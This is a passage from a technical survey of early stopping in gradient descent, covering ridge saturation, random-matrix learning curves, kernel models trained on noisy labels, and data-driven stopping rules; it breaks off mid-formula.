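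Gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time achieves this rate for every $\rho$, but ridge regression achieves it only up to $\rho=1$. For larger $\rho$, ridge's rate on some problems stays at $n^{-2a/(1+2a)}$ however it is tuned, a limitation called saturation. When $a=2$ and $\rho=3$, the exponent is $-12/13$ for descent and $-4/5$ for ridge on these problems, so with a million examples ridge's error is about five times larger, ignoring constants.

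Saturation comes from the shape of the ridge filter. In a strong mode, the unlearned part of the signal adds about $\lambda^2c^2/s$ to ridge's prediction error, compared with $s\,c^2e^{-2ts}$ for the flow. Ridge can shrink its term only by lowering $\lambda$, which increases the noise from all the weak modes, whereas the flow only has to run slightly longer.

The polynomial gap is also compatible with the earlier theorem that the flow's risk is never below ridge's when both are perfectly tuned. The theorem's lower bound of 1 on the risk ratio applies to risks averaged over a spherical prior, which gives the signal the same expected size in every direction and so makes ridge Bayes-optimal. Ridge is not guaranteed to be optimal for an individual signal, or for a prior that puts more of the signal in the strong modes. Real data often have most of their predictable structure in a few strong directions,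 and early stopping is then the better choice in theory. When the signal is spread evenly, the choice between the two methods hardly affects accuracy.

The word "dominates" in the paper's title refers to rates and ignores constant factors, so ridge may still be several per cent better on a given problem. The result also covers only non-negative penalties and step sizes up to $1/s_{\max}$. On some high-dimensional problems with little noise, the best ridge penalty is negative. Wu and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent can still match ridge on these problems if it uses step sizes between $1/s_{\max}$ and $2/s_{\max}$, where the iterates oscillate, but no one has proved this yet.

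### Descent against a single stochastic pass

The same paper compares gradient descent with one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each training example for only one update. Here neither method's risk is always within a constant factor of the other's.

A stochastic pass can do worse than full gradient descent because it makes only $n$ updates. Its flow time is therefore at most of order $n$, and a signal in very weak modes remains unlearned. Full gradient descent has no such limit on its flow time.

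In the more surprising opposite case, Wu and colleagues construct problems with one useful input direction of variance $n^{-0.9}$ and at least $n^2$ further directions that carry no signal and whose tiny variances add up to about 1. Every training example then has a combination of useless directions that barely overlaps with any other example's, and gradient descent can use it to reproduce the example's response. This has the same effect on the useful coefficient as a ridge penalty of about $1/n$ that no amount of training removes. A fraction of about $(1/n)/n^{-0.9}=n^{-0.1}$ of the signal is never learned, and the test error is at least of order $n^{-0.2}$ at every stopping time, even if the responses contain no noise.

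In a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, each example is new, so combinations specific to earlier examples don't help fit the next one. The error falls as $(\log n)/n$.

The example settles the theoretical question but has little bearing on data sets of realistic size. The stochastic pass must first learn the useful direction, and with these exponents its remaining squared bias is roughly $\exp(-n^{0.1}/\log n)$, which drops below $n^{-0.2}$ only at around $10^{30}$ examples.

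Wu and colleagues also show that such cases need a long tail of low-variance directions whose total variance is substantial. If the eigenvalues decay fast and without large gaps, as with $i^{-a}$ for $a>1$ or an exponential, gradient descent stopped at the right time is at most a constant factor worse than one-pass stochastic gradient descent, and sometimes polynomially better. Multi-pass stochastic gradient descent includes the one-pass method as a special case, and becomes gradient flow as the step size goes to zero and the number of passes grows in inverse proportion. With the best settings it can therefore do no worse than either.

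## Test-error curves when parameters and samples grow together

The risk formulas so far contain the eigenvalues of a particular data set, so a test-error curve requires computing those eigenvalues. For large random data sets, the eigenvalues approach a known distribution, so the whole curve follows from the number of examples per parameter, the noise level and the training time, without computing the eigenvalues.

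*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017; final version by Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky, 2020) derives the curve for a linear "student" that learns from a noisy linear "teacher". The teacher is a random vector $w^*$ of $p$ weights, each with mean zero and variance 1. Each of the $n$ random inputs has $p$ independent components with mean zero and variance $1/p$, so its average squared length is 1. The teacher labels each input with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $1/\sigma^2$.

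The number of examples $n$ and the number of parameters $p$ both go to infinity at a fixed ratio $\alpha = n/p$. (In the papers, the ratio is $\alpha = P/N$, where $P$ is the number of examples and $N$ the number of parameters.) In classical statistics $p$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, so $\alpha$ goes to infinity. The proportional limit also covers models with more parameters than examples, which are common in deep learning.

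Advani and Saxe sum the loss over the examples instead of averaging it. This removes the factors of $n$ from the formulas and changes only the unit of time. The eigenvalues $s$ are then those of $X^\top X$.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

No direction in this input distribution is special. The expected value of $X^\top X$ is $\alpha$ times the identity matrix, so with very many examples per parameter every eigenvalue would be close to $\alpha$. With a moderate ratio, chance gives some directions too much weight in the sample and others hardly any. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur showed in 1967 that the histogram of eigenvalues nevertheless converges to a fixed density,

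$$\rho(s) = \frac{\sqrt{(s_+-s)(s-s_-)}}{2\pi s}\quad\text{for } s_-\le s\le s_+,\qquad s_\pm = (\sqrt\alpha\pm1)^2.$$

If $\alpha<1$, a further fraction $1-\alpha$ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, because $n$ examples span only $n$ of the $p$ directions.

| $\alpha$ | Share of zero eigenvalues | Lower edge $s_-$ | Upper edge $s_+$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 0.086 | 2.914 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
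| 2 | 0 | 0.172 | 5.828 |

At $\alpha=1$ the eigenvalue density rises like $1/(\pi\sqrt s)$ near zero, so some eigenvalues are arbitrarily small. At any other $\alpha$, a gap separates the nonzero eigenvalues from zero. When examples are scarce, the gap arises because a few random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so each contributes an eigenvalue close to its squared length, which is about 1. At $\alpha=0.05$, for example, all the nonzero eigenvalues lie between 0.60 and 1.50.

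### From eigenvalues to test error

The new inputs also treat all directions alike, so the expected error of a prediction is $1/p$ times the squared distance between $w$ and $w^*$, plus the noise $\sigma^2$ in the new label. The sum over modes from the earlier risk formula becomes an average over eigenvalues, and in the limit an integral. For a student that starts at zero,

$$E(t)=\int\rho(s)\left[e^{-2ts}+\sigma^2\,\frac{(1-e^{-ts})^2}{s}\right]ds+\sigma^2,$$

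where the integral includes the zero eigenvalues, which contribute $1-\alpha$ when $\alpha<1$. Nothing random remains in the formula, so two large data sets with the same $\alpha$ and $\sigma^2$ have practically the same learning curve. Advani and Saxe ran 20 simulations with 300 parameters at each of the three ratios in the table, and both training and test errors agreed closely with the theory.

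Evaluating the integral at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 gives these test errors:

| Training time | $\alpha=1/2$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Best time (about 3) | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.46 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 4.29 | 0.40 |

Advani and Saxe plot test error against $\alpha$, the number of training examples per parameter, at times 5, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000 for a fixed signal-to-noise ratio. At time 5, error falls as $\alpha$ increases. At later times, a peak near $\alpha=1$ grows taller and sharper. By time 100, the student network trained with $\alpha=1$ has a higher error than both a student trained on half as many examples and an untrained student.

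The peak comes from the small nonzero eigenvalues, whose modes are both the slowest to learn and the noisiest. At $\alpha=1$ the nonzero eigenvalues extend down to zero, so there is always a slower mode left to learn. Integrating the noise term over the density $1/(\pi\sqrt s)$ gives a variance that grows as $0.66\,\sigma^2\sqrt t$. At $\alpha=1/2$ and $\alpha=2$ the gap between zero and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue stops this growth, and overtraining raises the error above its minimum by only about 0.07 and 0.05, respectively.

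In a real data set with $n=p$, the smallest of the $p$ eigenvalues is typically of order $1/p^2$, so the error levels off after a time of order $p^2$, by which point it can be very large.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, rederive the limit with a method from the physics of disordered materials and confirm it in simulations with 1,000 parameters. Their closed form for the error after infinitely long training is

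$$E(\infty)-\sigma^2=\begin{cases}1-\alpha+\dfrac{\sigma^2\alpha}{1-\alpha}, & \alpha<1,\\[2mm] \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\alpha-1}, & \alpha>1.\end{cases}$$

Without label noise the divergence at $\alpha=1$ disappears, and they show that the test error then falls throughout training.

Discrete descent is stable here if $\eta<2/(\sqrt\alpha+1)^2$, a bound that equals 0.5 at $\alpha=1$. Overtraining comes from modes with very small $s$, where $\eta s$ is tiny at any stable step size, so the flow approximates discrete descent most accurately in the modes that cause the peak.

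### Directions that never move

Advani and Saxe call the modes with eigenvalue zero, which never change during training, the frozen subspace. Nearly every weight changes in the original coordinates, and the frozen directions become visible only when the weights are expressed in the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$.

If the student starts at zero, its squared error in a frozen mode is 1, which comes entirely from the part of the teacher that the data don't determine. Random initial weights of variance $\sigma_0^2$ raise this error to $1+\sigma_0^2$, and training does not reduce it. For $\alpha>1$ there are no frozen modes, and long training removes the effect of the initial weights. At $\alpha=1$ the initial weights still increase the error somewhat, because training has to stop before their effect has decayed in the slow modes.

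Advani and Saxe estimate the size of the effect from optimally tuned ridge regression, whose error is close to that of early stopping. When the noise is low, the test error is approximately

$$(1+\sigma_0^2)(1-\alpha)+\sigma^2,\qquad \sigma\sqrt{1+\sigma_0^2}+\sigma^2,\qquad \frac{\sigma^2\alpha}{\alpha-1}$$

for $\alpha<1$, $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha>1$ respectively. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, initial weights as large as the teacher's raise the error from 0.51 to 1.01 at $\alpha=1/2$ and from 0.11 to 0.15 at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=2$ it stays at 0.02.

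### When to stop

The ideal ridge penalty is $\sigma^2$ here, so the best time for a single mode, when the flow matches ideal ridge, is

$$t=\frac1s\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{s}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The best training time grows only logarithmically with the signal-to-noise ratio. With $s=1$, raising the ratio from 10 to 1,000 increases the best time from 2.4 to 6.9. When the eigenvalues are spread out, finding the best time requires minimising $E(t)$ numerically. Advani and colleagues found that the formula with $s=1$ follows the numerical optimum well at $\alpha=0.05$, where the nonzero eigenvalues cluster around 1.

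The fit is worst near $\alpha=1$, as Advani and Saxe acknowledge. At exactly $\alpha=1$, the best stopping time grows in proportion to the signal-to-noise ratio, not logarithmically. In this case, for large $t$, the squared bias is about $0.40/\sqrt t$ and the variance about $0.66\,\sigma^2\sqrt t$, so their sum is smallest at $t\approx0.60/\sigma^2$. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the best time is about 60, compared with about 20 at $\alpha=1/2$ and 13 at $\alpha=2$.

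Early stopping works well even in this worst case. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, Advani and Saxe found that its test error was within 3% of optimal ridge's at every $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$, the low-noise approximation gives an excess error over the noise floor of $1.027\,\sigma$ for early-stopped flow and $\sigma$ for ridge, a gap of 2.7%.

### The limit theorem

Advani and Saxe insert the limiting eigenvalue density directly into the average. Ali and colleagues proved a theorem that justifies this step and allows unequal input variances. They average the loss over examples, so their eigenvalues are those of $\hat\Sigma=X^\top X/n$, and they draw the true weights from a spherical prior with expected squared length $r^2$. The data matrix is $X=Z\Sigma^{1/2}$, where the entries of $Z$ are independent with mean zero and variance 1, and $\Sigma$ is the true covariance. As $n$ and $p$ grow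 with ratio $\alpha$, the risk at any fixed time $t$ converges, with probability 1, to

$$r^2\int e^{-2ts}\,dF(s)+\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha}\int\frac{(1-e^{-ts})^2}{s}\,dF(s),$$

where $F$ is the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$. When $\Sigma$ is the identity, $F$ is the Marchenko–Pastur law, rescaled by $1/\alpha$. For most other covariances $F$ has no closed formula, but it can still be computed numerically.

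The proof uses the fact that convergence of the eigenvalue distribution implies convergence of the average of any bounded continuous function of the eigenvalues. At a fixed time $t$, both integrands are bounded, and the second never exceeds $0.41\,t$. This bound grows with $t$, so the theorem doesn't cover training to convergence. At $\alpha=1$ it can't be extended to do so, because the limiting curve itself grows without bound as $t$ increases.

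Convergence is fast. In the earlier comparison with ridge, the simulated and limiting curves already coincided with 500 examples and 1,000 features. Advani and Saxe require inputs without heavy tails, but the theorem requires only a finite variance.

Ali and colleagues give a second limit theorem for error on new inputs, which also depends on the eigenvectors when the input variances differ. The theorem needs stronger conditions, including a bound on the twelfth moments of the entries of $Z$.

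### Nonlinear students and handwritten digits

Advani and Saxe conclude that a larger model can reduce overtraining. The linear theory supports this only in part, because adding parameters to the linear student also adds weights to the teacher, which makes the task harder. In the table above, the student with $\alpha=1/2$ has a higher final error than the one with $\alpha=2$, even though both overtrain little. Testing the effect of model size therefore requires a fixed teacher.

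They therefore simulated a teacher network with 15 inputs and 30 hidden units (each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise) and drew 300 examples at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. The student networks had between 1 and 16,326 hidden units. They fixed the students' first layer at random values and trained only the output weights. Overtraining was greatest near 300 hidden units, where the number of trainable weights equals the number of examples. With early stopping, the largest student had the lowest test error. Without it, the best student had about 60 hidden units. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, the largest student was best even without early stopping, so the claim that very large models don't overfit holds in these experiments only for fairly clean data.

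When both layers were trained, overtraining peaked roughly where the total number of weights matched the number of examples. The error at the peak levelled off instead of diverging, which is one way the linear theory fails.

Advani and colleagues also trained networks to tell sevens from nines, using 1,024 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The labels are nearly free of errors, but they show that whatever part of the target a network can't represent acts much like label noise. Overtraining again peaked where the number of parameters matched the number of examples, and larger networks did better. This evidence is weaker than the rest because training ended after 5,000 passes through the data, compared with at least 75,000 in the other experiments, which made the peaks less distinct, and because the largest network had only 1,740 hidden units.

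### When some directions are faster than others

When inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, as real inputs do, the test error can have more than one minimum during training. *Multi-Scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) splits the input directions into a fast group and a slow group. The student learns the fast group and begins to overfit it, so the test error rises. Later it learns the slow group, and the error falls again. The paper's formulas are approximate because they replace the flow at time $t$ with ridge regression whose penalty is proportional to $1/t$, but they agree with simulations of the linear model. The same fall, rise and second fall appeared in a ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, trained with weak regularisation on images of which 15% had random labels. Stopping at the first rise in validation error would have missed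 the second fall.

*Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* studies whether the teacher is detectable in the learned weights when directions are unequal. The model has as many outputs as inputs, so its weights form a square matrix $A$. The teacher is a matrix $\theta vv^\top$ that acts along a single direction $v$ with strength $\theta$, and training starts from random weights. The paper examines the eigenvalues of $A+A^\top$ at each time. Noise alone produces a continuous band of eigenvalues. A strong enough teacher adds one eigenvalue outside the band, and its eigenvector points partly along $v$. If the teacher is too weak to do this, the leading eigenvector carries no information about $v$. The change between these two cases is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who established it in 2005.

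The paper sets half the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$ to 1 and half to a smaller value, 0.01 in the main example, so that its equations can be solved. Early in training, the fast half, with eigenvalue 1, learns the teacher while the slow half still has its initial weights, and the detection threshold for $\theta$ falls. Later the slow half fits noise, which its small eigenvalue amplifies tenfold, and the band widens. With as many examples as dimensions, the threshold falls to a minimum of 1.69, then rises to about 6.6 when the equations are solved for infinite time.

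The phase diagram plots this threshold against training time and shows three outcomes. A teacher with strength below 1.69 is never detectable, while one with strength above about 6.6 becomes detectable and stays so. At strengths in between, the separate eigenvalue exists only during a window of training time and then rejoins the noise band. The overlap between its eigenvector and $v$ peaks within this window, and the paper takes the time of the peak as the best stopping time.

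A second phase diagram, which varies the smaller eigenvalue, shows that the temporary window exists only if the eigenvalues of the two halves differ enough. When all directions have the same eigenvalue, the threshold falls throughout training, so a teacher that becomes detectable remains detectable. With fewer examples than dimensions, the frozen directions keep their random initial weights and add permanent noise. The lowest threshold rises from 1.69 to about 41 when there is one example per hundred dimensions.

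Simulations in 500 dimensions reproduced the predicted noise band at all the times shown, and at $\theta=6$ an eigenvalue separated from the band and later rejoined it. The window also appeared in simulations with a continuous power-law range of eigenvalues, at $\theta=2$ and $\theta=3$. In a two-layer nonlinear network with $\theta=15$, eigenvalues left the band in both layers at about time 0.5, and none remained outside it by time 20. In a small model using attention, as language models do, only one of the three weight matrices behaved this way. Another developed separate eigenvalues unrelated to the teacher, so a separate eigenvalue alone does not prove learning.

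The paper conjectures that these are the only three outcomes, but proves it only for nearly equal directions. It also leaves open how the overlap relates to test error. Because the model fixes the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$ by hand, it omits the random spread that causes the peak at $\alpha=1$. The model's window and that peak are therefore separate effects, although slow directions that fit noise late in training cause both.

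### Where the eigenvalues are not enough

The integral for $E(t)$ averages over teachers. This matters little when the inputs have the same variance in every direction, because all teachers of the same length then have the same test-error curve. When the variances differ, the average curve can be far from the curve for a teacher concentrated in the high-variance directions.

The test-error curve also depends on whether the components of the inputs are independent. Correlations change the eigenvalue distribution, and the number of parameters per example no longer determines where the small eigenvalues are. Bordelon and Pehlevan study inputs whose variances fall into widely separated groups. The model then learns the groups in stages, and at each stage the groups not yet learned act as additional noise, so the test error can peak at several sample sizes instead of one.

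The linear formula fails in a more basic way for random-feature models, which pass the inputs through a fixed random matrix before the trainable weights. The student networks with a fixed first layer are a nonlinear version of these models. In the linear version, the error vector evolves under the product of a random feature matrix and a random data matrix. This product is not symmetric, so its eigenvectors are not perpendicular and the total error is no longer the sum of separate errors from each mode. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the test error can then rise during training even when the labels contain no noise, most strongly when there are as many parameters as examples. With a symmetric matrix that has the same eigenvalues, the test error only falls.

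## Kernel models trained on noisy labels

Kernel models can fit any set of labels, including random ones, and their gradient flow has an exact solution. This makes them useful for studying whether early stopping is always worthwhile when labels are noisy. In the linear models covered so far, it nearly always was, unless the loss included a penalty.

A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a fixed function that measures how similar two inputs are. The model predicts by comparing a new input with every training example and adding up the similarities, with weights $a_i$ that training adjusts:

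$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,k(x_i,x).$$

Linear regression is the case where $k$ is the inner product $x\cdot x'$.

Let $K$ be the $n\times n$ matrix with entries $k(x_i,x_j)$, so that $Ka$ is the vector of predictions on the training inputs. Kernel gradient flow follows the gradient of the summed squared loss with respect to the function $f$ itself, not the weights. At each moment it adds to $f$ a multiple of $k(x_i,\cdot)$ in proportion to the current error on example $i$. In terms of the weights, with a start at zero,

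$$\frac{da}{dt} = y-Ka,\qquad a(t) = K^{-1}\bigl(I-e^{-tK}\bigr)\,y.$$

The predictions on the training inputs are then $(I-e^{-tK})\,y$. Along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $s$, the residual shrinks by the factor $e^{-ts}$, so if all the eigenvalues are positive, the model fits every label exactly in the limit $t\to\infty$.

A very wide neural network behaves like a kernel model because its parameters hardly move during training, so it stays close to its first-order Taylor expansion about the initial parameters. *Neural Tangents* (2019) reviews this result. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proved that the corresponding kernel stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit. The approximation leaves out learned features because the kernel's measure of similarity is fixed at the start, whereas a network of ordinary width adapts it to the data.

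### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, began with an experiment on real networks. They took 7,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs: 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 automobiles. The task was to tell cats from dogs, and a coin flip decided whether each automobile was labelled a cat or a dog. Nothing about an automobile predicts its label, so a network can only memorise the label. During training, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tracked the share of automobiles that the network still got wrong and its error on 2,000 new cats and dogs.

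The experiments compared several architectures with about 1, 10 and 100 trainable parameters per image, over 1,500 passes through the data. Networks with fixed random features, and small or shallow networks, behaved as the linear theory suggests. Their test error fell, then rose as they memorised the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks showed essentially no such rise and reached their best test error only after fitting every random label.

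The finding held under a different loss, data augmentation, other optimisers and batch sizes, and random labels on up to 80% of the images. It also held when the random labels went to cats and dogs instead of automobiles, although some of the deeper networks trained with squared loss then had a visible late rise. However, a network can classify every training image correctly without fitting the labels exactly. After 1,500 passes, the squared training loss was still positive and slowly falling, so the runs don't show what happens at convergence.

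### A kernel with a built-in penalty

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed kernel gradient flow on a synthetic problem from *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) to find out whether training to convergence can be exactly optimal despite noisy labels. The paper's appendix credits ChatGPT-4o with suggesting the model while one of the authors was preparing a talk.

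The inputs are random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and a hidden direction $w^*$ divides the sphere into two halves. The correct label is $+1$ in one half and $-1$ in the other. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the training labels are correct, and the rest are set by fair coin flips. Half of these are correct by chance, so $\varepsilon=0.2$ means that about 10% of the labels are wrong. The test error is the probability of putting a new input in the wrong half. As in the previous section, $n$ and $d$ go to infinity at a fixed ratio $\alpha=n/d$.

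The kernels have the form $k(x,x')=\phi(x\cdot x'/d)$ for a smooth function $\phi$. In high dimensions two different random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so their overlap $x\cdot x'/d$ is close to 0, where $\phi$ is practically a straight line. The overlap of an input with itself is exactly 1. Apart from a constant offset, which has no effect on the limiting errors, the kernel matrix is therefore close to

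$$K\approx A\,\frac{XX^\top}{d}+B\,I,\qquad A=\phi'(0),\quad B=\phi(1)-\phi(0)-\phi'(0).$$

The part with $A$ is ordinary linear regression, and it learns the shared rule. The part with $B$ contributes only when the kernel compares an input with itself. It lets the model correct its output at one training example without changing it anywhere else, and this is how the model fits exceptions. The kernel angle $\gamma$ describes the balance between the two:

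$$\tan\gamma=\sqrt{A/B}.$$

For example, the Gaussian kernel $\phi(r)=e^{-\beta(1-r)}$ has $A/B=\beta/(e^\beta-1-\beta)$. The angle is about 50° for a wide kernel with $\beta=1$ and about 34° for a narrower one with $\beta=2$.

Now let $s$ be an eigenvalue of $XX^\top/d$, let $b=B/A=1/\tan^2\gamma$, and measure time as $\tau=At$. In each mode the training predictions approach the labels at the rate $s+b$. At a new input only the linear part contributes, and its spectral filter is

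$$\frac{s}{s+b}\bigl(1-e^{-\tau(s+b)}\bigr).$$

This is the filter for gradient flow on linear regression with a ridge penalty $b$, when the loss is summed over the training examples. The kernel model eventually fits every training label, but on new inputs it predicts like a penalised linear model. The useless low-variance directions in the construction of Wu and colleagues had a similar effect, but the hidden penalty was harmful in that case.

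### The threshold

Stark and Steinberger showed that early stopping does not improve gradient descent on a penalised loss if the penalty is at least as large as the ideal one. Early stopping can therefore help a kernel model only if the model's built-in penalty $b$ is smaller than the ideal.

The ideal penalty follows from splitting each label into a part that is linear in the input and a remainder. The linear part has the coefficient $m=(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The remainder has variance $1-m^2$ and acts as noise. Some of it is present even without random labels, since a linear function can't reproduce a jump from $-1$ to $+1$. The ideal penalty is the noise variance divided by the signal variance per weight:

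$$b_c=\frac{1-m^2}{m^2}=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1.$$

In terms of the kernel angle, the threshold is

$$\tan\gamma_c=\left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right]^{-1/2}.$$

Stark and Steinberger's theorem is about squared error. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proved that this threshold also applies to classification error, and that it separates three regimes. The table gives an example of each, with 10% random labels and 1.5 examples per dimension. The errors at convergence come from evaluating their formulas.

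| Kernel angle | Built-in penalty | Test error during training | Test error at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18° | 9.5, too strong | falls throughout | 26.1% |
| 46° (threshold) | 0.94, ideal | falls throughout | 24.6% |
| 72° | 0.11, too weak | falls, then rises | 26.8% |

A kernel above the threshold is "rule-dominated" and benefits from early stopping. A kernel below it is "fact-dominated" and does best when trained to convergence, though another kernel would do better. The fully trained model at the threshold has the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time, even though it has fitted every random label. If training starts from zero, a rule-dominated kernel stopped at the best time comes close to this minimum but never reaches it.

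The number of examples doesn't appear in the threshold. Near the end of training only the modes with the smallest $s$ are still changing, so the outcome depends on whether those modes are noisier than the rest. At convergence, the variance that a mode adds to the predictions, per unit of agreement with the rule, is proportional to

$$\frac{s+b_c}{s+b}.$$

If $b<b_c$, this ratio is largest for the smallest $s$, so the last modes to converge are the noisiest and the test error rises at the end of training. If $b>b_c$, the last modes are the least noisy, and training to convergence lowers the test error. Changing $\alpha$ changes the Marchenko–Pastur distribution of $s$, which affects how much the test error rises or falls late in training, but not whether it rises or falls. Random initial weights don't change the threshold either, because their effect decays faster than the last modes converge.

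For a kernel with $\gamma=\pi/5$ (36°), the threshold is $\varepsilon\approx0.263$, and early stopping helps only when there are more random labels than that. Even then, the contours in the published plot mark gains of only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. Early stopping helps more for kernels further from the threshold. The 72° kernel in the table loses about two percentage points without it.

Above the threshold, tuned ridge regression is strictly better than gradient flow stopped at the best time. The ridge penalty adds to the built-in one, so the right amount raises the total to $b_c$ and gives the ideal filter in every mode. The flow can't do this at any finite time. Below the threshold, the built-in penalty is already too strong, so the best non-negative ridge penalty is zero and ridge regression gives the same predictor that the flow converges to.

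The constant offset slows discrete descent, although it is harmless in the flow. It gives $K$ one eigenvalue of about $n\phi(0)$, so the step size must be below roughly $2/(n\phi(0))$ for descent to be stable. The slowest modes converge at a rate of order $B$, so fitting the random labels takes a number of updates proportional to $n$ unless the user removes the offset first.

### From the kernel back to the networks

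Simulations with the full Gaussian kernel, in up to 4,000 dimensions, reproduced the predicted curves. On the cat, dog and automobile images, test error clearly rose late in training for Gaussian kernels of some widths, but rose little or not at all for others. This agreement is only qualitative, since Boncoraglio and Zdeborová picked the widths for illustration and the kernels that would benefit least from early stopping were not always the most accurate.

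The threshold still holds when inputs vary more in some directions than in others, provided the hidden direction $w^*$ is unrelated to those directions. It may change if $w^*$ lies mainly along the high-variance directions, as is common in real data.

The larger gap is that the theory assumes a kernel without explaining how a network would acquire a favourable one. A single fixed kernel is unlikely to account for the experiments, because its angle would have to be below about 9° to avoid a late rise at $\varepsilon=0.8$, whereas the best angle at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is 46°. So if the analogy is right, training must adapt the effective kernel to the amount of noise. In existing theories that do follow feature learning in shallow networks, by contrast, fitting noisy labels eventually hurts.

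### Choosing a stopping time from the training data

Finding the best stopping time on any of these curves requires knowing the true rule. The usual substitute is to measure the error on held-out data, but this leaves fewer examples for training and requires repeated evaluation. With a fixed kernel, the exact solution of the flow can be used to choose a stopping time from the training data alone.

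Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, proposed an early rule of this kind. Let $s_i$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. By time $t$ the flow has fitted roughly $\sum_i\min(1,ts_i)$ modes, and each adds some noise. In the form given in *Early Stopping for Nonparametric Testing* (2018), training stops when this count, times the noise level and divided by $n$, exceeds $1/t$, a proxy for the remaining squared bias. In simulations the rule compared favourably with stopping based on held-out data, but the user must know the noise level. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, extend it to the tangent kernels of language models to explain why a few passes of fine-tuning are enough. Their version also requires the distance between the pretrained function and the target,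 which nobody knows in advance, so it is more useful for explaining why short fine-tuning works than for choosing when to stop.

The discrepancy principle, an older idea, is to stop training when the average squared residual has fallen to the noise variance, since what remains is then presumably noise. The residual fluctuates too much for this to work well. Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, smooth the residual with the kernel, which damps the weak modes, and stop only when the smoothed residual passes the test at several degrees of smoothing at once. On synthetic data and on measurements of concrete strength, an earlier rule with a single degree of smoothing tended to stop too soon, and their rule reduced this problem. Their rule also needs the noise variance, which can be estimated.

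**The random-effects rule.** Yao, Wang and colleagues avoid the noise level altogether in *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference*. Suppose that the labels, minus the untrained model's predictions, are the sum of a random signal with covariance $v(e^{tK}-I)$ and independent noise with covariance $vI$. The best linear prediction of the signal multiplies the data by the signal's covariance and by the inverse of the total covariance:

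$$(e^{tK}-I)\,e^{-tK}=I-e^{-tK}.$$

This is exactly what the flow does by time $t$. Training time has become a parameter of a statistical model, and standard methods can estimate it from the data. Yao and colleagues use restricted maximum likelihood, a common method for estimating variances. With $s_k$ now the eigenvalues of $K$ and $c_k$ the components of the initial residual along its eigenvectors, the estimated time minimises

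$$n\log\sum_k c_k^2e^{-ts_k}+t\sum_k s_k.$$

At the minimum, the average of the $s_k$ weighted by $c_k^2e^{-ts_k}$ equals their plain average. Pure noise would be spread evenly over the modes, while signal makes $c_k^2$ larger in the strong ones. The rule therefore stops training when the weights no longer tend to be larger for the strong modes. The function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one.

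The same model provides a test of whether to train at all. If $t=0$, the labels contain no signal beyond the initial predictions and should vary no more along the strong modes than expected by chance. In simulations, the test's false-positive rate stayed at the intended 5%, and its power approached 1 as the sample grew.

Yao and colleagues tested the stopping rule on three synthetic regression problems with 1,000 training examples and networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Gradient descent with $\eta=0.01$ stayed close to the kernel flow, especially over the first 1,000 updates, so the fixed-kernel approximation was reasonable. The rule stopped after 104, 124 and 27 updates. The best stopping times were 3.7 to 8.9 times longer, but the test error had nearly levelled off by the time the rule stopped. In all three problems, the rule gave a slightly lower test error than stopping with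 a validation set.

They also predicted four clinical traits, including cholesterol and body mass index, from blood proteins in UK Biobank, a large health database. The rule's test errors were again slightly lower than those from validation, by 0.0009 to 0.0015 of each trait's variance. The rule was also three to six times faster, partly because they chose to run validation for 1,000 updates, while the rule stopped after 140 or fewer.

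They prove that the test error at the chosen time, divided by the lowest test error on the path, tends to 1 as $n$ grows. But both errors include the noise in the new labels, so with a fixed amount of noise the ratio can approach 1 even if the chosen time is far from the best one, as it was in the simulations. The theorem also requires that a large share of the eigenvalues be tiny compared with their average. The kernels in the Rules-and-Facts problem violate this condition, because $B$ keeps every eigenvalue away from zero. The random-effects rule always picks a finite time, even for a fact-dominated kernel, where the best time is infinite.

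**The Rademacher-complexity rule.** Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, stop where an upper bound on the test error is smallest. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random $\pm1$ labels. For a linear model with coefficient vector $w$ it leads to a bound on the expected absolute error of

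$$\frac1n\sum_i|y_i-w\cdot x_i|+\frac{2R\,\|w\|}{\sqrt n}$$

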